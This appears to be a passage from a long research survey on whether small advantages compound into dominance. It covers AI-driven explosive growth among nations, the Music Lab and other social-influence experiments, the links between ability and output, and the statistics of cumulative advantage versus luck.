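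A country could then build workers as it now builds factories. Twice as many robots, AI systems and factories could produce twice as much without any new ideas, which makes *p* equal to 1. Any new ideas they produce raise *p* above 1, unless scarce raw materials lower it again. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard models of research-driven growth generally become explosive once output can be reinvested in labour. Something similar may have happened before, when more people meant more ideas for growing food. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. The first premise is still disputed, as Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth much.

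If growth becomes superexponential, and countries neither trade nor copy each other, the largest economy eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson considers four objections to this conclusion.

Countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

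How quickly a majority grows into dominance depends on *p*. With *p* = 2, the value in Davidson's illustration, a bloc with 55% of world output would reach 99% by the time the rest of the world had grown about fivefold. With *p* = 1.5, the rest would first have to grow about 90-fold, and with *p* = 1.1, nearly five trillionfold. Davidson suggests that capturing all the sun's energy might raise output a billionfold. At *p* = 1.1, the bloc would have about 85% of world output after that much growth.

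**Self-sufficiency.** No country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade could temporarily cut output to a third. But if every country lost the same proportion, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate better terms. When output doubles every year or faster, a country soon recovers from a temporary loss. This reply assumes the leader is willing to become poorer for a while and doesn't lose a larger share of its output than other countries do.

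**Diffusion.** Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing how its performance improved with more computing power. Foreign engineers can also take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

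The leader's own companies would help spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. Workers in a German factory might use an American AI to learn how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson thinks only a large, coordinated effort could stop the technology from spreading, for example by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

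If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody sets the precedent. Davidson finds two replies to this objection persuasive. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

He concludes tentatively that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would.

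The lead would also be temporary unless the country used it to gain a lasting advantage. Once technology reached its limits, the others would catch up, as in the last stage of the six-month example. Davidson suggests that a country with 90% of world output could make its position permanent by taking 90% of the solar system's resources before the others caught up.

A company would have much less time. In Davidson's example, the company has $1 trillion of machines and factories, the rest of the world has $400 trillion, and a rival will match the company's AI in nine months. To catch up with the rest of the world by then, the company would have to double its machines and factories every month. Davidson thinks this is possible but unlikely.

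### Copying at machine speed

Kokotajlo disagrees with Davidson about how hard it would be to stop diffusion. He argues that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at a human pace, even if AI in the leading country makes progress 100 times as fast, so a product would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had copied it. He also expects secrecy to become easier when AIs do the research. Fewer and fewer people would know anything worth stealing, and a human spy can't join a research team of AI systems in a data centre.

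Davidson agrees that there would be less spying, but he thinks countries learn more from products and publications than from spies. If AI speeds up invention 100-fold, he sees no reason it shouldn't speed up copying just as much, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replies that this requires the followers to have AI of similar quality, but he is considering a leader whose rivals won't have it for months or years.

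The dispute is largely about what AI the followers can use, and when. Davidson accepts that a country relying on AI six months behind the leader's might copy too slowly while software was improving fastest. But he expects software progress to slow at some point, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If it then took many more years to build the new robots and factories, they could still catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industry by then.

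## Experiments that run the same competition several times

In the models, feedback can carry a worse product to the top as well as a better one. It is hard to tell which has happened in a real market, because a market has only one history. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) illustrates the problem with Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies. The book may have been lucky and might as easily have flopped, or it may have been what readers wanted and the publishers failed to see it. The sales figures fit both explanations. To find out which is right, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication and count how often the book became a hit.

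Researchers can't rerun a real market, but they can build a small artificial one and start several identical copies of it. They can also hand out early success at random in a real market and see whether the recipients do better later.

### The Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called the Music Lab. Its 14,341 visitors, mostly Americans under 25, could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. The songs were by little-known bands. The researchers excluded any band that had played in more than 10 US states, for example, and two music experts recognised none of the remaining bands.

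The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the site divided them among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own counts. All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and the same mix of people. If they ended up more different than eight groups of people choosing independently would, early choices must have influenced later ones.

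The researchers did this twice, with different displays. The first 7,149 visitors saw the songs in a grid, in random order. The next 7,192 saw them in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds. The change made popularity matter much more. According to Salganik and Watts, visitors to the grid worlds had about a 20% chance of trying the most popular song and a 7% chance of trying an average one. With the sorted list, the chances were almost 50% and 5%.

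Popularity counts made success more unequal, even though the 48 songs were the same throughout. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality and is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. In the sorted-list experiment, the coefficient was 0.19 among people who saw no counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. In the grid worlds, it was between 0.28 and 0.42. Salganik and Watts compare the gap between the grid and list worlds to the difference in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Nigeria.

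The counts also made success harder to predict. The researchers defined a song's unpredictability as the average difference between its market shares in any two worlds, so a song that has the same share in every world scores zero. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) gives the downloads of one song, "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky, in the eight grid worlds: 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28. Any two of these numbers differ by 13 on average, compared with the five or six expected if people had chosen independently. Across all songs, unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the grid, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

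Quality still limited how well or badly a song could do. The researchers measured quality by a song's market share among people who saw no counts, so a "better" song is one that more people like when they choose alone. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged success over the eight worlds, they found that small differences in quality near the top went with larger differences in success, especially with the sorted list. This is a convex payoff, and social influence produced at least part of it. A slightly better song would therefore be disproportionately more successful on average, but it might still lose in the single world where a real band competes.

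Salganik and colleagues suspect that this is why experts are so bad at predicting hits. If they are right, no amount of skill or information would allow a precise prediction, and a cleverer record company would gain little by studying the songs more closely.

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-list experiment with 2,930 older and more international visitors. Success was about as unequal as before, but different songs succeeded. One acoustic ballad, which had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. The results also varied less from world to world. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because each person listened to twice as many songs, which made them less likely to overlook the good ones.

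### Turning the chart upside down

In the original experiment, a song that took an early lead might have been lucky, good or both. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, separated luck from quality by showing some of their 12,207 visitors false download counts. After an initial period, they swapped the counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second and the 47th, and so on down the list. Two worlds continued from these false counts and a third from the true ones.

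*Leading the Herd Astray* reports that false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the very best songs recovered. The false chart also hurt the market as a whole, since visitors to the two inverted worlds downloaded about a quarter fewer songs than visitors to the unchanged one.

The best songs probably recovered because popularity affects only part of the decision. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the original Music Lab data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A good song at the bottom of the list therefore had few listeners, but a large proportion of them downloaded it. Each download helped it move up the list, and more people tried it as it rose.

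van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives figures for the song that had fallen from first place to last. Among the second half of visitors it was already ahead of the song that had replaced it, by 75 downloads to 74 in one inverted world and 99 to 58 in the other.

### Why crowds often correct themselves

Van de Rijt thinks such recoveries are normal. A worse product can hold its lead only if newcomers choose it at a rate at least as high as its current share. Suppose 15% of people would choose product A over product B without seeing what others chose, but by accident 95% of the early choosers picked A. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's share, so fewer of the next group choose A, and eventually B takes the lead. In the urn models this corresponds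 to *b* below 1, where the effect of early luck fades.

The evidence mostly fits. In the inverted worlds, the swap had put a worse song ahead of a better one in 20 of the 24 pairs, and the better song gained ground in all 20. Van de Rijt also split the original Music Lab downloads into early and late halves, and found that the ranking of songs moved closer to their ranking by quality in 15 of the 16 worlds. He accepts that influence made the winners' margins larger and less predictable, but he doubts that it changes the order much in the long run.

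Even when following the crowd would be rational, people follow it too little for a mistake to last. Van de Rijt cites a laboratory experiment in which people were paid to guess which of two urns a ball had come from, after seeing earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of people guessed wrong, so the share of wrong guesses fell.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show a complete recovery, so van de Rijt ran another with 5,068 people and seven pairs of options, including wallpapers, pieces of music and environmental ideas. In each pair, he gave the less popular option a fake head start of about 93% of the votes. The option that more people preferred when they saw no counts still ended up ahead in all seven pairs. But even in the closest pair, 59% of people preferred that option, so the experiment leaves open whether a crowd would correct a false lead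 as reliably when preferences are more evenly split.

Van de Rijt also tried a version in which people could choose only between the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the newcomer got it automatically. This time the worse option locked in for two of the seven pairs. A leader that restricts what buyers can see, perhaps by filling shelf space, may therefore be much harder to dislodge than one that is merely popular.

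Self-correction also depends on enough choosers trusting their own judgement. The number who do could change when some choosers are AI agents, since copies of a single model might all follow the crowd or all ignore it. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) extends the study of herding, or choosing things because they are popular, to people who interact with bots.

### Random head starts on real websites

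Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, describes three explanations that sociologists have for runaway success: luck, bandwagons and quality that isn't visible at first. van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, ruled out hidden quality by giving early success to random people on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. People chosen at random are no better on average than anyone else, so if they do better later, the early success must be the reason.

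The team also varied the size of the gift on some sites. On Kickstarter, it gave zero, one or four donations to projects that had not yet received any money. The later papers by van de Rijt and his colleagues give enough detail to compare the results on three of the sites.

| Site | Random gift | Later success, compared with no gift |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | One donation | 4.3 times as many donations |
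| Kickstarter | Four donations | 8.2 times as many donations |
| Epinions | One positive rating | 1.3 times as many positive ratings |
| Epinions | Four positive ratings | 1.2 times as many positive ratings |
| Change.org | 12 signatures | 1.3 times as many signatures |

Early success seems to have had diminishing returns. On Kickstarter, the first donation made a large difference, but three further donations less than doubled the later ones, and chance could explain that increase. On Epinions, the larger gift did slightly worse than the smaller one. Although the gifts attracted more donors on Kickstarter, Van de Rijt adds that they made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goal.

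The petition result could also be chance, since petitions given the extra signatures gained an average of only 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the others. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They posted 400 petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers. Excluding people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to attract one more. That extra signature would then attract 1/150 of another, so the feedback dies out almost immediately. The effect might be stronger if the signatures came from friends, or if popular petitions also reached more people.

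A single vote had a larger effect in Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's (2013) experiment, *Social Influence Bias*. Over five months, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Some comments got an up vote as soon as they appeared, some got a down vote and others got neither. A fake up vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average.

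A fake down vote had no lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, it attracted more down votes but also more up votes, and the comments ended up with about the same rating as those the researchers had left alone. Users of this site corrected undeserved criticism but not undeserved praise, so an unearned advantage could last.

### Songs can't reinvest or fight back

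Because the researchers assigned people or gifts at random, these experiments are strong evidence that popularity itself causes more popularity. The size of the effect is much less certain outside the websites where they measured it. Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention.

Feedback could also be stronger for firms and states, which can reinvest their gains. But their rivals can copy them or fight back, whereas a band in the Music Lab could do nothing about a bad start. The experiments can't show whether reinvestment or rivals' responses would matter more.

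The experiments also started with finished products, and none of them measured whether better thinking had produced a better song. A song counted as better if more people liked it.

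## Measurements of ability and output in individuals

Psychologists and economists have compared people's test scores with their later job performance and earnings. If each gain in ability raises output by more than the last, a small cognitive edge adds the most output among people who are already very able.

Ability affects pay through several steps, and the relationship at each step has its own shape. Ability affects performance, which is how well someone does the job. Performance affects output, such as patents or sales, and output affects pay. A slightly better novelist may write a slightly better book that sells ten times as many copies, while a slightly better clerk processes a few more forms for the same salary. A convex relationship at one step is therefore not evidence that the relationship at another step is convex.

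### Skills that multiply

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, the physicist William Shockley (1957) found that some scientists published at least 50 times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak. Shockley suggested that research requires many abilities at once, and that their effects multiply.

The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* sets out one version of Shockley's argument, in which publishing a paper takes eight steps: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing well enough, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with the revisions. If a scientist's rate of publishing is proportional to the product of the chances of success at each step, someone who is 50% better at every step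 publishes nearly 26 times as much.

Someone 5% better at each of Shockley's eight steps publishes 48% more, because 1.05⁸ is 1.48, while someone 5% better only at thinking of problems publishes 5% more. A cognitive edge therefore raises output more than proportionally only if it helps with most of the steps, and some of them depend more on persistence than on thinking. Commenters on the post add that a scientist who is bad at one step can find a co-author who is good at it.

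Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applies the same idea to teams. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although thousands of other components worked. In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, and a worker's skill *q* is the average share of the product's value that remains after the worker does a task. If everyone has the same skill, output is proportional to *q*ⁿ. With ten tasks, raising *q* from 0.90 to 0.95 raises output from 35% to 60% of the maximum, a 72% increase.

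Better workers also tend to end up on the same teams. Raising one worker from 90% to 95% adds 63% more output if the other nine are at 95% than if they are at 90%, so the better team can pay more for the better worker. Better teams also waste less machinery, so it makes sense to give them more of it. If a third of output goes to capital, a common assumption in economics, the extra machinery raises the power in the example from 10 to 15, and the workers at 95% earn 2.25 times as much as those at 90%.

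The model assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. Many kinds of thinking don't fit this assumption. Suppose each worker can easily check a task and repeat it once if it fails. The weaker worker's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, and the stronger worker's rises from 95% to 99.75%. Over ten tasks, the better team's advantage falls from 72% to 8%. An actor with many mediocre thinkers and an easy way to check their work could nearly match one with fewer, better thinkers.

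Kremer argues that the model fits several facts about economies. For example, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at ordinary banks, as we would expect if good secretaries work with good bankers. In the early 20th century, one New England textile worker did as much work as 2.3 German workers, or nearly six Indian or Japanese workers, with the same equipment. Small differences in reliability could produce gaps this large. But Kremer accepts that each fact may have other causes. The comparisons also don't include any measure of the workers' cognitive ability.

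### Superstars and chief executives

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen analysed how a performer who is only slightly better than others can attract many more customers. Listeners would rather hear one excellent singer than several mediocre ones, and recordings let one singer reach a million people for little more than it costs to reach a thousand. The best singers can therefore serve most of the market. This disproportionate gain comes from copying technology and the audience's tastes, so a dentist who is slightly better than other dentists doesn't get the same benefit.

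Pay can also rise steeply because of the job a person gets. Autor (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that wages need not be proportional to skill when output depends on the worker's job, machinery or customers. Chief executives are the most extreme example. Gabaix and Landier assume in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* that an executive's talent raises a firm's value by some percentage. The same talent is then worth more in a larger firm, so the largest firms outbid the others for the best executives.

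Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by 0.016%, or $4 million for a firm worth $25 billion. Yet the best executive earns over 500% more than the 250th. This gap comes from differences in firm size. A firm's size is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the largest firm is about 250 times the size of the 250th. Pay rises with about the cube root of firm size, so a 250-fold difference in size produces about a 6.3-fold difference in pay.

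Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% difference in talent from their model of pay, without testing any executives, so it can't also serve as evidence for the model. The better evidence is that pay has followed firm size. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American firms and the pay of their chief executives both rose sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that the two kept moving together after 2003. From 2007 to 2009, firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

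The relationship does not always hold. American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, although firms grew, and Japanese pay does not seem to have followed the 1980s boom in share prices. Critics of high pay think that executives take advantage of weak boards. Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that if a few firms overpay, others may have to match them, which could raise all executives' pay without any change in talent.

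Even if the model is right, its convex curve describes the executive's pay, not the firm's gains. A firm would be almost as strong under the 250th-best executive as under the best. The steep pay scale at the top of business therefore gives little reason to expect a slightly cleverer actor to dominate its rivals.

Shockley found that scientists in research laboratories had to produce 30% to 50% more to get a 10% raise. At that rate, a scientist with ten times a colleague's output would earn only about twice as much. A laboratory could therefore gain a lot by hiring the most productive scientists, though how much they contributed would not be apparent from their salaries.

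### How much workers differ

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) uses the standard deviation to compare the spread of workers' output in different kinds of job. If output follows a bell curve, a worker one standard deviation above the average does better than about 84% of colleagues.

| Complexity of the job | Extra output of a worker one standard deviation above average |
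|---|---|
| Low | 19% |
| Medium | 32% |
| High | 48% |

Hunter and colleagues excluded sales jobs from these figures because output varies considerably more among salespeople. They also corrected for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are, and for hiring, since employers have already screened out some of the weakest applicants.

The differences between workers are thus larger in jobs that require more thinking. But the figures don't show whether output rises convexly with ability within any of these jobs, that is, whether the second standard deviation of ability adds more output than the first. Even if output rises in a straight line with ability in every job, it could still rise convexly across the economy if abler people move into complex jobs, where the same advantage makes more difference.

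In 2012, Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis tested whether individual achievement follows a bell curve or a power law, in which a small elite can produce a large share of the total. The power law fitted better in the great majority of their 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes.

James Beck and colleagues replied in 2014 that much of this skew came from how O'Boyle and Aguinis had measured performance. For instance, the two had counted researchers' papers in leading journals, where most authors have one paper and nobody in the sample can have fewer, so the counts were bound to cluster at the minimum. Beck and colleagues found that measures covering more of the job, and allowing workers to score low as well as high, gave distributions much closer to a bell curve.

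The power law was also tested against weak alternatives. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, notes that researchers often fail to compare power laws carefully with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Multiplying many factors together, as in Shockley's model, tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which is also skewed but has fewer extreme results than a power law.

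The dispute is partly about which step each side measures. Supervisors' ratings are closer to performance, but they usually have a maximum score, which can hide an exceptional worker. Counts of papers or sales measure output and have no upper limit. Performance might follow a bell curve while output is highly skewed.

### What skewed output says about ability

Even if the best scientists publish 50 times as much as others, small differences in ability don't necessarily have enormous effects. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability isn't, since scientists may cite whichever paper already has the most citations. Successful novelists similarly gain fans who buy their next book. Both this kind of cumulative advantage and luck can produce the same skewed pattern as Shockley's multiplied skills.

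An example shows how much the explanation matters. Suppose output has a lognormal distribution, and a scientist two standard deviations above the median on a log scale publishes 7.4 times as much as the median scientist. The table shows how much people of high ability would publish, on average, compared with people of average ability. All three rows have the same distribution of output.

| Correlation of ability with the logarithm of output | Ability one standard deviation above average | Ability two standard deviations above average |
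|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.82 times |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 7.39 times |

Output rises with ability along a strongly convex curve if ability explains all the differences in output between people, and doesn't rise at all if ability explains none of them, even when some scientists publish far more than others. At a correlation of 0.3, the curve is only mildly convex: the first standard deviation of ability adds 35% of the average person's output, and the second adds 47%. The skew of output limits how steep the curve can be, but finding the actual slope requires measuring ability separately.

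### Test scores and later success

For many years, the standard estimate of the correlation between scores on general cognitive tests and job performance was 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31. Researchers can measure job performance only in the applicants who were hired, and these people usually differ less in ability than the full applicant pool, which lowers the observed correlation. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for this.

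The revision considerably reduces the estimated value of an edge. Based on Hunter and colleagues' figures, a worker in a complex job who scores one standard deviation above average on the test would be expected to produce 24% more than average with the old correlation and 15% more with the new one. In a simple job, the new figure would be about 6%. These calculations assume that performance rises with test scores in a straight line. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), a paper about personality tests, notes that the same assumption underlies both hiring from the top of a ranked list downwards and the usual calculations of how much such hiring is worth.

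In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris compared cognitive ability in youth with later outcomes such as education, income and health, using data on 48,558 people from four long-running British and American studies. Most of the relationships were close to straight lines. They found no threshold above which extra ability stopped helping, and almost no cases where it did harm. This is evidence against both strongly diminishing and strongly increasing returns to ability, at least on the scale of the tests.

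The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, covers the top of the ability range in more detail. Its researchers gave children of about 12 or 13 a university entrance test designed for students several years older, which was hard enough to distinguish between children within the top 1%. Decades later, those who had scored in the top quarter of this group had more doctorates, publications and patents than those in the bottom quarter.

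Such differences can look convex because the achievements are rare. Suppose ability is linearly related to performance, with a correlation of 0.5, but only people whose performance is three standard deviations above average get a patent. A person two standard deviations above average in ability has a 1% chance of getting one, and a person three above has a 4% chance. The extra standard deviation quadruples the chance of a patent, although it improves performance no more than any other standard deviation does. The steep curve is relevant for an actor that needs only one major breakthrough, while the straight line is relevant for one that gains from the total amount of good work.

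A Swedish study seems to contradict these results. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the earnings of 59,387 men with their scores on cognitive tests taken at military conscription. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

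This finding describes the average ability of men at each level of pay, whereas a cleverer actor wants to know the average pay at each level of ability. The two relationships can have different shapes. If each extra point of ability raised a man's expected pay by more than the last, but luck, family and choice of profession caused even more variation in pay, the very highest salaries would go mostly to men with extraordinary luck or connections, and average ability among them would level off. The Swedish plateau is good evidence that something besides cognitive ability separates the highest earners from the merely well paid, but it doesn't show that extra ability stops raising pay.

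### Computers and the value of being clever

The value of an edge also depends on what tools everyone else has. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, compare this with physical strength. A crane lets a weak person lift nearly as much as a strong one, while a hammer helps the strong person more, because they can swing it harder and for longer.

Computers seem to have narrowed the productivity gap between more and less able people. Bigoni and colleagues describe a forthcoming study by Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella of white people born in the United Kingdom between 1940 and 1984. The study divides them into three groups by date of birth and, within each group, compares the most able third with the least able third among people with the same level of education. The most able third's productivity advantage was smaller in each later group, which had used computers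 and the internet more. The decline was clearest among graduates in non-routine and cognitive jobs, where an advantage in thinking might seem most useful. Lifetime earnings rose substantially for graduates in the least able third and fell slightly for the others.

Over the same period, graduates became more productive relative to people who had only finished school. A researcher who used education to measure cognitive ability would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about computers.

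The study estimates productivity with a statistical model rather than measuring output directly. Bigoni and colleagues also warn that computers may not be the cause, since much else changed in Britain between these generations, and that the results may differ in other countries.

In most early experiments, generative AI helped less skilled people more. An AI assistant made inexperienced customer-support workers much more productive but hardly helped the best ones, and weaker writers gained the most from ChatGPT. Chess was an exception, since stronger players benefited more from AI feedback. Bigoni and colleagues call the evidence fragmentary. They also mention a theory that AI will take over routine thinking and leave a few highly creative people to work on the questions it can't answer, which would make differences in ability among the top people matter more.

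All these results concern people with access to the same tools. If one company's employees can use a much better AI than their rivals can, similar human ability won't close the gap.

### Beyond the human range

Whether output rises convexly with ability also depends on the units of ability, and test scores have no natural unit. Test designers convert people's ranks into IQ scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 100 to 115 therefore may not represent the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

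A change of scale can therefore remove the convexity. If output doubled with every 15 points of IQ, its graph against IQ would get steadily steeper. But if ability were measured on a scale that also doubled every 15 IQ points, the same data would form a straight line. A similar problem affects reliability in Kremer's model. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it cuts errors by a factor of ten and lets a team complete a chain of tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. The same difficulty arises when comparing AI companies' revenue with their models' capability scores.

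Ranks are still useful within the human range. An employer can ask how much more someone in the top 1% produces than someone in the middle, whatever numbers the scale gives them. By the scale's definition, only about one person in 77 billion would score 200, which is more than nine times the number of people alive. Because there are no ranks beyond the human range, saying that an AI system has an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

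Suppose the units were not a problem, and output rose by 15% with the first standard deviation of ability, as in the example of complex jobs. Each further standard deviation might add the same amount again, or it might add 15% of the new total.

| Standard deviations above average | Same amount added each time | 15% added each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 times average output | 1.15 times |
| 3 | 1.45 times | 1.52 times |
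| 10 | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 30 | 5.5 times | 66 times |

The two curves are hard to tell apart among people. Only about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, so even a representative sample of 48,558 would include only about 66 of them, and their output would also vary for many other reasons. The curves would differ enormously for a hypothetical thinker at 30 standard deviations, but both might fail long before that point. Gabaix and Landier's estimates imply that there is a maximum talent for human executives, and they don't indicate what an executive above it would be worth.

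Speed and quantity of thinking have natural units. A system that runs twice as fast does twice as much thinking per hour, and two copies do twice as much as one. But the people in these studies differ mainly in how well they think, so we can learn little from the results about speed or quantity.

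## Career records: separating skill from accumulated luck

A scientist who wins three large grants in a row may be better than her colleagues, or the first grant may have helped her win the other two. The career record looks the same either way. A dominant person, firm or country is therefore not proof that a small cognitive edge grows into dominance, because the winner may have had no edge.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, named the second possibility after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that famous scientists get too much of the credit when they publish with an unknown colleague, or when they and an unknown scientist make the same discovery separately. In this process, called cumulative advantage, credit brings equipment, money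 and good students, which help the famous scientist do more work.

Prizes can exaggerate small differences too. The French Academy had only 40 seats and left out Descartes, Molière and Proust, who in Merton's phrase occupied the 41st chair. The 40th-best and 41st-best candidates may be almost equal, but only one gets the honour.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton describes two papers that the biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back in the same journal, each as lead author of one. The paper led by Lewontin, who was better known, collected about 525 citations, and Hubby's collected about 310. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, so readers may have had more reason to cite Lewontin's.

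Merton also asked why the gaps don't widen forever. If they did, Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller University should have ended up with nearly all American Nobel laureates, but they had only about a third. He cites Allison, Long and Krauze, who found that inequality in publications grew as a group of chemists and biochemists aged, but inequality in citations did not.

### Two explanations, one record

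Derek de Solla Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, used a variant of the Pólya urn to show how unequal results can become when nobody is better than anyone else. Suppose each scientist has an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red is a success, and the scientist puts the ball back with another red one. Drawing black ends the game. The chance of success is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. Multiplying these chances shows that a fraction 1/(*n* + 1) of the scientists have at least *n* successes. Out of 1,000 scientists, about 500 never succeed, about 100 succeed at least nine times, and about ten succeed at least 99 times.

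Now suppose that past success doesn't help anyone. Each scientist has a fixed chance of success, *p*, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A scientist has at least *n* successes with probability *p*ⁿ, which again averages 1/(*n* + 1) across all scientists. Those with more successes are again more likely to succeed next time, but here because the weaker scientists have already dropped out.

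The two populations produce exactly the same records, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart with any amount of data on who succeeded how often. The researcher also needs either a measure of ability from before the contest or an early success unrelated to ability, like the random gifts in the website experiments.

### How many rounds an edge needs

Luck can accumulate even if being ahead doesn't help. Suppose two rivals start at the same size and every round multiplies their size by some amount. The better one grows by 1 percentage point more per round on average, but luck typically moves each rival's growth up or down by 20 points, independently of the other's. Over *n* rounds, the effect of skill grows in proportion to *n*. The effect of luck grows only in proportion to the square root of *n*, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If we measure growth in logarithms, the chance that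 the better rival is ahead is:

Φ(0.01*n* / (0.20 × √(2*n*)))

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The better rival is ahead 59% of the time after 40 rounds and 84% after 800.

| Skill edge per round | Ahead after 40 rounds | Ahead after 800 rounds | Rounds needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 59% | 84% | about 2,200 |
| 2 points | 67% | 98% | about 540 |
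| 5 points | 87% | almost 100% | about 90 |

A rival with half the edge needs four times as many rounds to be equally sure of leading. A chief executive who makes two decisive bets a year would take 400 years to complete 800 rounds, while someone who makes one such bet a day would take just over two years. An actor that decides quickly and often therefore gains much more from a small advantage in judgement.

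However, a round counts only when it produces a real outcome, so deciding faster doesn't help if each decision takes a year to play out. The rounds also have to be independent. If 800 decisions come in 40 batches of 20, and all the decisions in a batch share the same luck, the better rival's chance falls back to 59%. This could happen to an actor that runs many copies of one AI system, if the copies all make the same mistake.

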